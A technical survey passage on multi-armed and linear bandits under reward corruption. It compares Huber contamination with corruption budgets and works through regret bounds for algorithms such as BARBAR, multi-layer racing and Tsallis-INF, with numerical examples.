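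With infinitely many samples, Basu and colleagues bound the contamination error by 2βε/(p − ε), where p is the probability that a genuine reward lies within β/2 of its mean. The bound holds only if β is at least about 4σ and p exceeds 5ε, so ε must be below 1/5. A smaller β reduces the effect of contamination, but if the true distribution is skewed, it also moves the estimate up to 2σ²/β away from the true mean.

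At ε = 0.01 and β = 4σ, the guaranteed error is about 0.11σ from contamination and 0.5σ from skew. Raising β to 10σ changes these to about 0.21σ and 0.2σ, which lowers the total from 0.61σ to 0.41σ. The best choice of β is roughly σ/√ε, which gives a total error of order σ√ε. When the learner knows only a bound on the variance, bias of this order is unavoidable, so no other estimator can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

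For clean but heavy-tailed data, β of about σ√n is a good choice because large observations are genuine and carry information. This choice fails under contamination because the bound grows with the sample size. With 10,000 samples, β would be 100σ, and false rewards at a rate of 1% could move the estimate by about σ. The estimate stays robust only if β remains bounded as n grows.

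## Converting a total into a fraction and back

Suppose a site knows that about one click record in a hundred is false, but its algorithm's guarantee assumes a corruption budget C. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, setting C = εT is nearly right, where ε ≈ 0.01 is the fraction of false records and T is the number of rounds. Converting a budget into the fraction C/T is riskier, because a budget does not limit which rounds are corrupted.

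### From a fraction to a total

For rewards between 0 and 1, the total change is at most the number of corrupted rounds. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines both quantities and uses this inequality to carry results from one to the other. It proves that the regret of an upper-confidence-bound algorithm grows more slowly than T if the total change stays below (log T)^(1−a), for a constant a between 0 and 1. The same limit on the number of corrupted rounds also keeps the total change below this bound, so the result covers that case too. Attack results transfer in the opposite direction, because an attack that needs only order log T corrupted rounds also needs a total change of only order log T.

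Under Huber contamination the number of false rewards is binomial with mean εT, and nothing caps it, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out. By Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, with probability at least 1 − δ it is at most

εT + √(2ε(1 − ε)T log(1/δ)) + (2/3) log(1/δ).

With a million rounds, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the mean is 10,000 and the bound is about 10,375. Markov's inequality uses only the mean, and at the same confidence it gives a bound of ten million, which is more than the number of rounds. It remains useful when the alterations are not independent because the adversary bases each one on earlier ones.

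Suppose an algorithm has regret at most R(C), with probability at least 1 − δ, against any adversary with budget C. Let C be the bound above. If the contamination stopped as soon as the number of false rewards reached C, the guarantee would apply. Stopping changes the outcome only if the number of false rewards would have exceeded C, which has probability at most δ. So under the original contamination, the regret is at most R(C) with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and C is only slightly larger than εT.

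The result is useful only if R(C) grows slowly enough. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) lists earlier guarantees that contain a C² term. For C = 10,000 that term is 100 million, a hundred times the largest possible regret over a million rounds with rewards between 0 and 1. Such a guarantee is vacuous once ε exceeds 1/√T, which is 0.001 here.

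The budget also counts changes to arms that the learner does not pull, so the total can depend on the number of arms. If each of K arms had its own independent coin, at least one arm would have a false reward in up to a fraction Kε of the rounds. But the learner sees only one arm per round, so when the coins do not depend on the true rewards, a single coin for all arms produces the same observations and keeps the expected total at or below εT.

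### What the adversary knows

The budget guarantee also has to hold against an adversary that knows at least as much as the one in the contamination model. The adversary of Gupta and colleagues sees all true rewards up to the current round, but not the arm that the learner is about to pull. An oblivious Huber adversary knows less than this, so the conversion works. A prescient adversary also knows future rewards, so it could use false rewards now to steer the learner towards an arm in rounds when that arm's true reward happens to be low. Proofs of budget guarantees usually assume that the uncorrupted rewards the learner collects are a fair sample, and this would no longer be true.

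Some adversaries see the pulled arm before they act. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that such an adversary is equivalent to one that plans a change for every arm in advance but has only the change to the pulled arm counted. Under Huber contamination with a shared coin, seeing the pull does not increase the total, because the coin determines which rounds are contaminated and the largest planned change in those rounds is still at most 1.

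Under the cap that Niss and Tewari use, it matters whether corruption is totaled over the pulled arms or over the largest planned change in each round. The cap limits the false share of each arm's rewards to ε at every moment, so adding up the arms gives at most εT false rewards on every run. But the adversary chooses which pulls to falsify. It can plan to falsify the best arm's reward in each of 1,000 rounds, and if the learner pulls that arm only once in those rounds, it falsifies only one reward. The sum of the largest planned changes is then up to 1,000, while the sum over pulled arms is at most 1. The conversion therefore needs a guarantee in terms of the sum over pulled arms, and such a guarantee can be weaker. In linear bandits, where the mean reward is a linear function of d features of the action, Liu and colleagues find that corruption adds regret of order d times the sum over pulled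 arms, or √d times the sum of the largest changes. Neither factor can be improved in general.

### Rewards without a bound

The conversion fails if false rewards can take any value, because a single outlier can then use up any total budget. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (2025) therefore uses a count budget, which limits the number of false values but allows each one to be infinite. Bayesian optimisation looks for the maximum of an unknown function by choosing where to measure it next.

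Clipping can restore the conversion when extreme honest rewards are rare. Wei and colleagues consider means between 0 and 1 and noise that is no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. They clip rewards to the range from −c log(1/δ) to 1 + c log(1/δ), where c is a constant. With high probability, this changes only false rewards.

For normal noise and a million rounds, a range from −6 to 7 is wide enough, since the chance that any uncorrupted reward falls outside it is at most about 0.2%. After clipping, no alteration can exceed 13, so 10,000 corrupted rewards change the total by at most 130,000, which is 13 times the budget for rewards in a range of width 1. With heavy-tailed rewards, a range that holds nearly all uncorrupted observations may be so wide that the converted guarantee is useless.

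### From a total to a fraction

A budget of 10,000 over a million rounds allows a change of 0.01 in every round, which would make every record false. So the budget limits the share of records with large changes, but not the share of false records.

Choose a threshold s, and let m be the number of rounds in which the change exceeds s. If there are any such rounds, they use more than s·m of the budget, so m is less than C/s. As a share of all rounds this is less than

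C/(sT),

and in every other round the change is at most s. With 10,000 units over a million rounds, fewer than 2% of rounds can have a change above 0.5, and fewer than 10% a change above 0.1. For a threshold of 0.02 the limit is 50%, which is too high for any robust estimator to cope with.

The learner can now treat the large changes as contamination with ε = C/(sT) and allow for the small ones separately. With the median or the trimmed mean, the learner only has to add s to the error bound. If no observation moves by more than s, then for every k the kth smallest observation also moves by at most s, and so do the median and the trimmed mean.

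A corruption budget of C can move an ordinary average over all T rounds by at most C/T, which is 0.01 in the million-round example. Under the threshold argument, with rewards between 0 and 1, a share C/(sT) of arbitrary records can shift the average by up to C/(sT), and the small changes can shift it by up to s more. The sum of the two is smallest at s = √(C/T), where it equals 2√(C/T), or 0.2 in the example. This is 20 times the direct bound, so the threshold argument makes sense only for algorithms that need a contamination fraction.

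*Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024) proves a similar result for data points with many coordinates. If the points move by ρ on average, one can set aside a fraction ε of them so that the mean squared movement of the rest is at most of order ρ²/ε. In one dimension, the threshold argument is enough. After the fraction ε that moved most is set aside, each remaining point moved by at most ρ/ε, and their average movement is at most ρ, so their mean squared movement is at most ρ²/ε. For ρ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the root mean square is at most 0.032, although a single remaining point may have moved by 0.1. The proof is harder with many coordinates because points may move in different directions and the same set has to work for every direction.

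The threshold is unnecessary when rewards take only a few values. For clicks, recorded as 0 or 1, the total change equals the number of corrupted rounds. If star ratings from one to five are rescaled to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, each alteration changes the reward by at least 0.25, so a budget of C allows at most 4C corrupted rounds.

Statisticians make the same distinction with two distances between distributions. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) explains that a total variation limit bounds the probability that an observation changes at all, while a Wasserstein limit bounds the expected size of the change. The Wasserstein limit suits data from hospitals whose imaging methods differ slightly, because these differences shift every measurement a little without creating outliers. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) notes that neither distance controls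 the other in general. One extreme value with a tiny probability can make the Wasserstein distance arbitrarily large, and a tiny shift in every value can make the total variation distance 1. The two distances are equal when rewards are 0 or 1. For example, lowering a click rate from 60% to 59% requires false records for 1% of visits.

### Spending the budget in one place

Dividing the budget by the number of rounds gives the corruption per step, C/T. *Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking* (Zhong, Cheung and Tan, 2021) states its guarantees for finding the best arm in this form. Because C/T is an average, two very different attacks can have the same value. For example, a budget of 10,000 over a million rounds gives a C/T of 0.01, whether the adversary changes rewards by 0.01 in every round or by a full unit in only 10,000 of them.

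Other measures distinguish these attacks. Wei and colleagues also use the square root of T times the sum of the squared changes, which is at least C and at most T times the largest change. When the adversary spreads the budget evenly, all three quantities are 10,000. When it makes 10,000 changes of size 1, C is still 10,000, but the square-root measure is 100,000 and T times the largest change is 1,000,000. A guarantee that depends on one of the larger measures is therefore much weaker against a concentrated attack.

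The measure based on the largest change comes from the theory of misspecification, in which the learner's model of the rewards may be wrong by up to η in every round. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022) shows that an algorithm for corrupted rewards can treat this as a budget of ηT. For a model with d features, the regret then includes a term of order dηT, compared with √d·ηT for an earlier algorithm that was designed for misspecification and is given η. The term is larger by a factor of √d because the algorithm for corrupted rewards also protects against uneven corruption that exceeds η in some rounds, which cannot occur under misspecification.

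The adversary can make all its changes early, so the share of false records in the first n rounds can be as high as C/n, or 1 if n is smaller than C. With a budget of 10,000, all of the first 10,000 records may be false, half of the first 20,000, and a tenth of the first 100,000. To account for this, Qin and Zhang's algorithm for a count budget sets how much it explores at each stage using the sum of C and a logarithmic term, divided by the number of rounds so far.

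Under Huber contamination, each record is false with probability ε, regardless of what came before. With ε = 0.01, about 10 of the first 1,000 records are false, and the chance of 25 or more is below one in 20,000. Over stretches much longer than 1/ε records, the fraction of false records stays close to ε.

An early attack can do lasting harm even when its average rate is negligible. In *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, Zhang and Wang (2026) study platforms that choose which seller or video creator to show. They call a policy fair if it favours one option over another only when the favoured option has a higher true expected reward. They prove that an attack whose total change C is constant, up to logarithmic factors, can cause a number of unfair decisions proportional to T without changing the order of the regret. This is possible because, when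 options have equal or nearly equal rewards, choosing the wrong one loses the platform almost no reward but deprives the other seller or creator of exposure. As T grows, C/T approaches zero, but the share of unfair decisions does not.

### Aiming at one arm

An adversary can also use most of its budget on one arm. Suppose a learner pulls one arm once every 100 rounds for a million rounds. An adversary that knows the schedule can use all 10,000 units of its budget on those 10,000 pulls and falsify every one.

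The learner can prevent this by choosing at random, if the adversary has to act before the pull. Suppose the learner instead pulls the arm with probability 1/100 in each round. The adversary can still alter the arm's reward in 10,000 rounds, but the learner pulls the arm in only about 100 of them. About 1% of the arm's roughly 10,000 observed rewards are false, the same as the corruption per step.

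Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this for an algorithm that works in stages and chooses arms at random with fixed probabilities within each stage. In a stage of N rounds with total corruption C, the estimate for any arm is wrong by at most 2C/N plus ordinary random error, with high probability. The corruption term depends on the length of the stage, so an arm that the learner rarely pulls is no easier to attack than any other. Zhong and colleagues also choose arms at random for this reason.

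A random choice of arm doesn't stop the adversary from using its whole budget in an early stage. It also doesn't protect against an adversary that sees the pull first or can predict it. Liu and colleagues note that a deterministic algorithm is always predictable, so an adversary that knows the algorithm can place all its changes on the arms the learner is about to pull.

### Datasets

Replacement contamination is a count budget over records instead of rounds: the adversary can alter εN of a dataset's N records. It can concentrate these alterations on one action. If the dataset covers m state-action pairs, at least one pair has at most N/m records, so the adversary can falsify at least a fraction mε of that pair's records, or all of them if mε exceeds 1. This limits what any offline learner can achieve.

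An adversary that can replace records can also imitate random (Huber) contamination at a lower rate. In the argument given by *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), the adversary generates a randomly contaminated copy of the data, in which each record differs from the original with probability at most ε/2. It then makes the same changes to the real dataset, which is possible unless more than εN of the N records differ. With 10,000 records and ε = 0.01, the expected number of differences is at most 50 and the adversary may change 100 records, so it can almost always make all the changes. A method that withstands replacement at rate ε therefore also withstands Huber contamination at rate ε/2. For large samples, the two rates can be much closer.

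The reverse conversion fails because a Huber adversary cannot remove genuine records of its choice, as *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes. If an advertisement has a click rate of 1%, an adversary that can replace 1% of the records can erase nearly every click. No rate of Huber contamination below 100% can bring the click rate to zero.

Seeing the sample before corrupting it is a separate advantage for an adversary. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) shows that, for independent samples, adversaries that see the sample are equivalent to those that don't but can make the same kinds of change, provided the learner can collect enough additional data. The extra data can matter in practice, since *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) finds sharp differences between the two kinds of adversary in mean testing.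 The equivalence keeps the permitted kinds of change the same, so it does not make replacement equivalent to Huber contamination.

### A million rounds with two arms

Suppose a learner chooses between two arms for a million rounds. The arms give rewards of 0 or 1, with true means of 0.6 and 0.5. One adversary has a budget of C = 10,000. Another uses Huber contamination with ε = 0.01, which produces 10,000 false rewards on average.

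The first adversary can make the arms look the same by changing one in six of the better arm's rewards of 1 to 0, which lowers that arm's recorded mean to 0.5. This uses 0.1 units of the budget per round on average, so the budget lasts about 100,000 rounds. During that time the learner can only guess, and if it splits its pulls evenly, its regret is about 5,000.

The adversary can make the budget last twice as long by altering both arms at once. If the two rewards are independent, the better arm returns 1 and the other returns 0 in 30% of rounds. The adversary swaps the rewards in one in six of those rounds, which gives both arms a recorded mean of 0.55. The budget counts only the larger of the two changes, so this uses 0.05 units of budget per round, and the arms look the same for about 200,000 rounds. The adversary could instead record a 0 for the better arm every time, but this uses 0.6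 units per round, so the budget lasts only about 16,700 rounds.

The Huber adversary's best attack is to report 0 for the better arm and 1 for the other whenever it can. The recorded means are

0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 and 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.505.

The gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.089 in every round. The number of pulls needed to detect a gap scales with the inverse square of the gap, so the learner needs about 26% more pulls to tell the arms apart, and its regret can still be of order log T.

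Treating the Huber adversary as one with a budget of about 10,375 is safe but pessimistic. The guarantee must then cover more than 100,000 rounds in which the arms look identical, which coin flips at this rate will practically never produce. Treating the budget of 10,000 as Huber contamination at a rate of 0.01 is wrong, because under that model there would be a visible gap between the arms in all of those rounds.

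A corruption budget does slightly more damage than Huber contamination at the same rate, even if the adversary spreads the budget evenly. With a budget of 0.01 per round, the adversary can swap the two rewards in one in thirty of the rounds where the better arm gives 1 and the other gives 0. The recorded means become 0.59 and 0.51, a gap of 0.08. The Huber adversary can't choose its rounds, so some of its false rewards replace records that already have the value it wants. For the same reason, hiding the gap for all million rounds takes a budget of 50,000, but about 90,900 false rewards under Huber contamination.

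| Starting limit | Converted limit | Conditions | What the conversion loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination at rate ε | Corruption budget slightly above εT | Rewards between 0 and 1; the budget guarantee allows for what the adversary knows | The guarantee also covers early and targeted attacks that coin flips almost never produce |
| Huber contamination with unbounded false rewards | Budget of about εT times the width of the clipping range | The range contains nearly all honest rewards | A factor equal to the width, which may be huge for heavy tails |
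| False share of at most ε for each arm at every moment | Sum of changes to pulled arms of at most εT | Rewards between 0 and 1 | Needs a guarantee against an adversary that sees the pull |
| Count budget of m rounds | Corruption budget of m | Rewards between 0 and 1; only rewards altered | Treats small changes as if they were of size 1 |
| Corruption budget C | Count budget of C | Rewards of 0 or 1 | Nothing, but the corrupted rounds can be anywhere |
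| Corruption budget C | Share below C/(sT) of large changes, plus changes of at most s elsewhere | Any threshold s above 0 that keeps the share tolerable | Error of up to about 2√(C/T) for an average that can move by only C/T |
| Corruption budget C | Error of at most 2C/N for each arm over N rounds, plus random error | Random pulls with fixed probabilities; the adversary acts before the pull | Up to a factor of 2; the adversary can still concentrate on one period |
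| Model error of at most η in every round | Corruption budget of ηT | The algorithm tolerates this budget | A factor of √d in the regret bound for a linear model with d features |
| Huber contamination at rate ε/2 | Replacement contamination at rate ε | Enough records to make an excess of false ones unlikely | Up to a factor of 2 in the rate |
| Replacement contamination at rate ε | Huber contamination | Impossible in general | A Huber adversary cannot remove chosen genuine records |

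## Online regret under a fixed total

In the million-round example with true means of 0.6 and 0.5, an adversary with a budget of C = 10,000 hid the difference between the arms for at least 100,000 rounds, and a learner that split its pulls evenly lost about 5,000 in expected reward over that time. No other way of choosing arms has a better worst case, because the adversary could run the same attack with the arms swapped.

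### The regret that no learner can avoid

Arm 1 is better by Δ in world A, and arm 2 is better by Δ in world B. In either world, the adversary lowers the better arm's rewards to match the other arm's. This uses Δ of the budget per round, so the budget lasts for C/Δ rounds.

The learner observes the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Every pull of arm 2 adds Δ to the regret in world A, and every pull of arm 1 adds Δ to the regret in world B. Over C/Δ rounds, the two regrets add up to

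Δ × C/Δ = C,

so the regret is at least C/2 in one of the worlds. For C = 10,000 that is 5,000, whatever the gap, provided the run lasts at least C/Δ rounds. A small gap is cheap to hide, so the learner has to guess for longer, but each wrong guess costs less.

Lykouris and colleagues give the case Δ = 1 and note that the bound applies to every algorithm, regardless of its performance on clean data. According to Gupta and colleagues, a lower bound of order C holds even if the learner knows C. If the adversary moves both arms to the midpoint between them, the budget lasts twice as long and the bound rises from C/2 to C. With K arms, one of them better than the rest by Δ, averaging over the K possible worlds gives (1 − 1/K)C, so the number of arms makes little difference to this bound.

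These results concern clean regret. Observed regret can stay at order √T for any C, so Lykouris and colleagues prove a separate lower bound on it for algorithms whose regret on clean data is of order log T/Δ. For some budgets C, their observed regret is of order C with constant probability under some attack. Such budgets can be as large as nearly any power of T with an exponent below 1.

The proof uses the fact that, with two arms and a fixed gap, such an algorithm pulls the worse arm only about log T times on clean data. The run can be divided into about log T stretches, each ending at three times the round where it began, so in at least one of them the algorithm pulls the worse arm only a constant number of times in expectation. Suppose this stretch runs from round C to round 3C.

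The adversary now takes a world in which arm 1 is better by Δ and makes it look worse by Δ for the first C rounds. All later rewards are genuine, but the learner tries arm 1 only a few times in the next 2C rounds. With constant probability, it does not detect the change from those few rewards and loses Δ in almost every one of these 2C rounds. Measured in observed rewards, the learner gains at most about ΔC over arm 1 during the attack and then loses about 2ΔC, so it is still behind by order ΔC.

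### A race between fast and slow elimination

A learner that knows C can protect the best arm from false elimination by widening each confidence interval by C/n. In the analysis by Lykouris and colleagues, the wider intervals can lead the learner to pull a bad arm another 6C/Δ times, which adds up to 6C to the regret. For C = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1, this is 60,000 more pulls and up to 6,000 more regret. The learner incurs this extra regret even if nobody tampers with the rewards.

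To avoid this extra regret on clean data, the method runs two copies of the elimination algorithm. In each round, a random draw selects the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. Each copy learns only from its own pulls. The adversary must act before the draw, so on average the slow copy receives at most one unit of corruption out of C. With probability at least 1 − δ, it receives at most log(1/δ) + 3 units, or about 10 for δ = 0.001. Slightly wider confidence intervals are enough to account for this corruption.

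The fast copy uses ordinary confidence intervals and finds the best arm quickly on clean data, but it may eliminate that arm under attack. The slow copy corrects this error, because the fast copy also drops any arm that the slow copy eliminates. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner plays one that the slow copy has not eliminated.

This version still needs C to set the probability of selecting the slow copy. The full algorithm, which Lykouris and colleagues call a multi-layer race, avoids this by running about log T copies and selecting copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). For a budget of 1,000, the tenth copy is selected in about one round in 1,024 and receives about one unit of corruption, and slower copies receive even less. When a copy eliminates an arm, every faster copy drops it too, so the learner doesn't have to find out which copy is slow enough.

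The slow copy needs about 1/Δ² pulls of a bad arm to eliminate it, up to logarithms. It acts in only one round in C and takes turns among up to K arms, so this takes about KC/Δ² rounds. In the meantime, the misled faster copies may play the bad arm almost every time, losing Δ per round. The regret from each bad arm is therefore of order

KC/Δ,

up to logarithmic factors, on top of the usual regret on clean data.

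This is far above the lower bound of order C, and the constants are large. For the two-copy version with two arms, C = 1,000, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the proof allows the slow copy about 42,000 pulls of each arm. At one pull per 1,000 rounds, these pulls would take about 85 million rounds, so the guarantee is vacuous for a run of one million rounds.

### BARBAR

The factor 1/Δ arises because a misled copy can keep playing a bad arm until a much slower copy has finished. Gupta and colleagues remove this factor with BARBAR ("Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse"), an algorithm that never eliminates an arm. It divides the run into epochs of increasing length and maintains an estimate of each arm's gap, starting each estimate at 1.

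At the start of epoch m, the algorithm plans to pull arm i

n_i = λ/(estimated gap of arm i)²

times, where λ = 1024 log(8K log₂T/δ). The length of the epoch, N_m, is the sum of these numbers. In every round of the epoch, the algorithm chooses arm i with probability n_i/N_m, independently of what it has seen in the epoch so far. An arm that looks bad still gets some pulls in every epoch.

At the end of the epoch, the algorithm computes each arm's average by dividing its total reward by the planned number of pulls n_i. It then makes a cautious estimate of the best mean by subtracting one sixteenth of each arm's old gap estimate from that arm's average and taking the highest result. Each arm's new gap estimate is this value minus the arm's average, or 2^(−m) if that is larger. The algorithm then discards the epoch's rewards and keeps only the new gap estimates.

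Suppose the true means are 0.6 and 0.5, the run lasts ten million rounds and δ = 0.001. Then λ is about 13,100. Ignoring random error and corruption, the algorithm plays both arms equally often for the first four epochs, which last about 26,000, 105,000, 420,000 and 1.7 million rounds. The limit 2^(−m) keeps both gap estimates equal until it drops below the measured difference between the arms. In the fifth epoch, the estimates are 0.0625 for the better arm and 0.092 for the worse one, so the algorithm plays the worse arm in about 31% of rounds. This share falls to about 10% in the sixth epoch. The constants simplify the proof but would be wasteful in practice, since the algorithm plays both arms equally often for over two million rounds.

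Because the algorithm chooses arms at random, the corruption in an arm's observed rewards is proportional to the number of times the arm is pulled. Averaging divides by that same number, so corruption shifts the arm's average by the total change C_m in the epoch divided by the epoch's length.

The adversary can adapt its changes to earlier draws, so Gupta and colleagues use a concentration inequality that allows for this. With high probability, the error in every arm's average is at most

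2C_m/N_m + (old gap estimate)/16.

The second term is random error. It is proportional to the old gap estimate because the algorithm pulls arms with small estimated gaps more often. The factor 1/16 comes from the constant 1024 in λ.

An error of order C_m/N_m can make a bad arm look nearly best only if its gap is of the same order or smaller. In the next epoch, the algorithm plans at most λ4^m pulls of that arm. The corrupted epoch had at least λ4^(m−1) rounds, so this is at most 4N_m pulls. The extra regret from the arm is therefore of order

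(C_m/N_m) × 4N_m = 4C_m.

The error has a smaller effect on later epochs, because each gap estimate depends slightly on the previous one. This influence shrinks by a factor of eight per epoch, while the maximum number of pulls grows by a factor of four. The later losses therefore form a series in which each term is half the one before, and their sum is also of order C_m. Adding up the epochs gives order C for each arm, and adding up the arms gives order KC. The whole bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, is of order

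KC + (sum over bad arms of log T/Δ_i) × log(K log T/δ),

where Δ_i is the gap of arm i. On clean data this is worse than the regret of UCB1 by roughly a logarithmic factor.

BARBAR can lose this much. Gupta and colleagues consider a best arm that always gives a reward of 1 and K − 1 others that always give 0. In a late epoch, when the algorithm plays the best arm almost all the time, the adversary changes all of that arm's rewards to 0. Every arm now looks the same because the algorithm has discarded its earlier data, so it pulls each arm about C times in the next epoch, which adds about (K − 1)C to the regret. Discarding old data limits how long false rewards can do harm, but it also lets the adversary erase everything the algorithm has learned.

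The factor K disappears if the learner knows C. The learner can then extend every epoch to at least order C rounds by giving extra pulls to the leading arm, so even if all the corruption falls in one epoch, it cannot distort the estimates by much. Gupta and colleagues also remove the factor when the learner knows the smallest gap or the best arm's true mean. They leave open whether an algorithm without any of this information could do the same.

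### Tsallis-INF and the number of arms

Tsallis-INF, an adversarial bandit algorithm, removes the factor K from expected regret. Zimmert and Seldin (2018) designed it to perform well on both genuine and fully adversarial rewards without advance information about which kind it will receive. It works with losses, which are one minus the reward when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

After each pull, the algorithm divides the observed loss by the probability with which it chose that arm, and adds the result to the arm's running total. These totals are correct on average even for arms that it rarely pulls. In round t it chooses arm i with probability

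t/(L_i − x)²,

where L_i is the arm's estimated total loss and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm has no epochs and never estimates the gaps.

On clean data, after t rounds, a bad arm with gap Δ has a total loss about Δt higher than the best arm's, so the learner chooses it with probability about 1/(Δ²t). With a gap of 0.1, that is roughly 1% at round 10,000 and 0.01% at round one million. Summing these probabilities over T rounds gives about (log T)/Δ² pulls of the bad arm. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the regret is about (log T)/Δ.

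A budget of C can shift each total by at most C on average, while the true difference grows in proportion to t. After a small multiple of C/Δ rounds, the true difference exceeds this shift, and the learner's regret by then is only of order C.

Zimmert and Seldin prove this with two inequalities for the observed regret. The lower one says that it is at least the clean regret minus 2C, and so at least proportional to how often the learner chooses bad arms, apart from that 2C. The upper one follows from the algorithm's update rule, and grows only with the square root of how often it chooses them. If the learner chose bad arms too often, the lower bound would exceed the upper one. Expected observed regret is therefore at most

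4 × (sum over bad arms of log T/Δ_i) + 2C,

plus smaller terms that do not depend on C. Clean regret is at most 2C higher. The proof assumes a single best arm, but their experiments suggest that this assumption is unnecessary.

With two arms, a gap of 0.1, a million rounds and C = 100, the full bound on expected clean regret is about 1,150. For C = 10,000, another of their bounds is better. It limits observed regret to 4√(KT) + 1, or about 5,700, for any sequence of losses. Adding 2C gives a clean regret of at most about 25,700, roughly two and a half times the lower bound of 10,000 from moving both arms to the midpoint.

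Once C is large compared with log T/Δ, the bound on expected observed regret grows only with √C. Lykouris and colleagues proved a lower bound of order C on observed regret that holds with constant probability. The two results are compatible because runs in which the learner gains from false rewards can offset the high-regret runs in the average. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* gives similar √C bounds for linear bandits. Such bounds can hold only for observed regret, since clean regret must grow in proportion to C.

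### Why a total suits regret

Regret and the corruption budget are both sums over rounds, measured in units of reward. Each unit of corruption adds a limited amount of regret, regardless of when the adversary uses it. That amount is of order K for BARBAR and constant for Tsallis-INF. An early attack, which ruins ordinary elimination, therefore adds no more regret to these algorithms, in order of magnitude, than a late attack of the same size. The guarantee holds without any assumption about the share of false rewards at any particular time.

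The learner also does not need to know the budget C. BARBAR and Tsallis-INF run the same way whatever C is, and their guarantees depend on the corruption that actually occurs. This is useful because a platform rarely knows how much fraud to expect, and an algorithm that had to plan for the worst case would incur extra regret even when there was little fraud.

Dividing the regret bound by T gives a term of order C/T, which goes to zero as T grows if C grows more slowly than T. For example, if C = √T, then C/T is about 0.00003 after a billion rounds.

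When a constant fraction ε of the rewards is false, setting C = εT makes the bound proportional to T. No algorithm can remove this linear term, because an adversary with that budget can force a regret of at least εT/2 on some problems. At ε = 0.01, this lower bound is 5,000 for every million rounds. The Huber adversary cannot save its corruption for later rounds, and logarithmic regret is still possible if the gap is large enough.

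An algorithm can be agnostic in this way only if the adversary has to act before the pull. Suppose an algorithm has regret of at most R on clean data when the two arms have means 0.5 and 0.4. It pulls the second arm at most 10R times on average. If the second arm's true mean is raised to 0.6, an adversary that sees each pull can lower the reward by 0.2 whenever the algorithm pulls that arm, using at most 2R total corruption on average. The algorithm behaves exactly as before, so it loses 0.1 in almost every round.

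With R = 1,000 and a million rounds, about 2,000 units of corruption cause regret of about 99,000. An adversary that had to commit to its corruption before a random pull would need 200,000 units.

### Linear bandits

In a linear bandit, an action's mean reward is a weighted sum of its d features, and the learner has to find the weights. The available actions may change from round to round, as when a site has different articles to show each visitor. The standard algorithm estimates the weights by regression and computes the uncertainty of its prediction for each action. It then plays the action with the highest plausible reward. On clean data its regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

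A false reward does most harm when the learner has little data about similar actions, because the regression then relies heavily on that one observation. Earlier algorithms simply widened their confidence intervals to allow for this in every round, which led to a regret term of order dC√T. The algorithm in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* instead gives each observation a weight of

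min(1, α/u),

where u is the uncertainty about the action when the learner chose it. An observation about a familiar action gets full weight, and one about an unfamiliar action gets less. One unit of corruption can then add at most α to the error in the fitted weights, and C units can add at most αC.

Random noise already causes an error of order √d, so the learner sets α to about √d/C, which keeps the error from corruption at the same order. The lower weights slow down learning about unfamiliar actions, and this adds regret of order d^1.5/α, which equals dC. The total is of order

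d√T + dC,

up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10, a million rounds and C = 100, the two terms are 10,000 and 1,000. The earlier term dC√T would be a million, which is vacuous. If the best action is always ahead of the others by at least Δ, the clean part improves from d√T to d²/Δ.

This guarantee covers an adversary that sees the chosen action, and C counts only the changes to chosen actions. The factor d is unavoidable in that model. When d actions share no features, the problem is an ordinary bandit with d arms. If one arm is better than the rest by Δ, the adversary can hide this by lowering that arm's reward only when the learner pulls it. If the learner spreads its pulls evenly, the budget lasts for dC/Δ rounds. The learner picks a worse arm in all but C/Δ of them, and loses (d − 1)C. Favouring some arms does not help, because the best arm could be one that the learner rarely pulls.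 With ten arms and C = 10,000, the loss is 90,000, compared with 9,000 when the adversary must make the corresponding attack before the pull.

Setting α requires knowing C. If C is unknown, one can use a guess G instead, and the regret is of order d√T + dG as long as the true total is no larger than G. Choosing G = √T does not change the order of the regret on clean data, and the bound then covers up to 1,000 units of corruption in a million rounds. If the true total exceeds G, the bound no longer holds and the regret may be proportional to T.

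The same paper proves that this trade-off is unavoidable. Any algorithm whose worst-case regret on clean data is R can suffer linear regret once C reaches order R/d. The argument is like the one for two arms, except that the adversary can target whichever of the d directions the learner explores least. If the budget counts the largest change to any action, a model-selection method by Wei and colleagues makes the algorithm agnostic and keeps its regret at order d√T + dC.

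Three papers from 2026 extend the additive bound to other kinds of reward. In generalised linear bandits, the mean reward is a curved function of the weighted sum, as in logistic models of click rates. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* proves a corruption term of order dκC for a known budget, where κ is one over the smallest slope of the curve. With a logistic curve and click rates between 1% and 50%, the smallest slope is about 0.01, so κ is about 100. The paper's lower bound is of order dC, so the true regret from corruption may be up to κ times smaller than the guarantee.

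The algorithm also accounts for differences in precision between observations. A click rate averaged over 10,000 page views has much less random noise than one averaged over 100. A learner would normally give the more precise rate more weight, but an adversary can falsify it just as easily, so the extra weight would also magnify any corruption. The algorithm therefore gives precise observations more weight only up to a limit that depends on how unfamiliar the action is.

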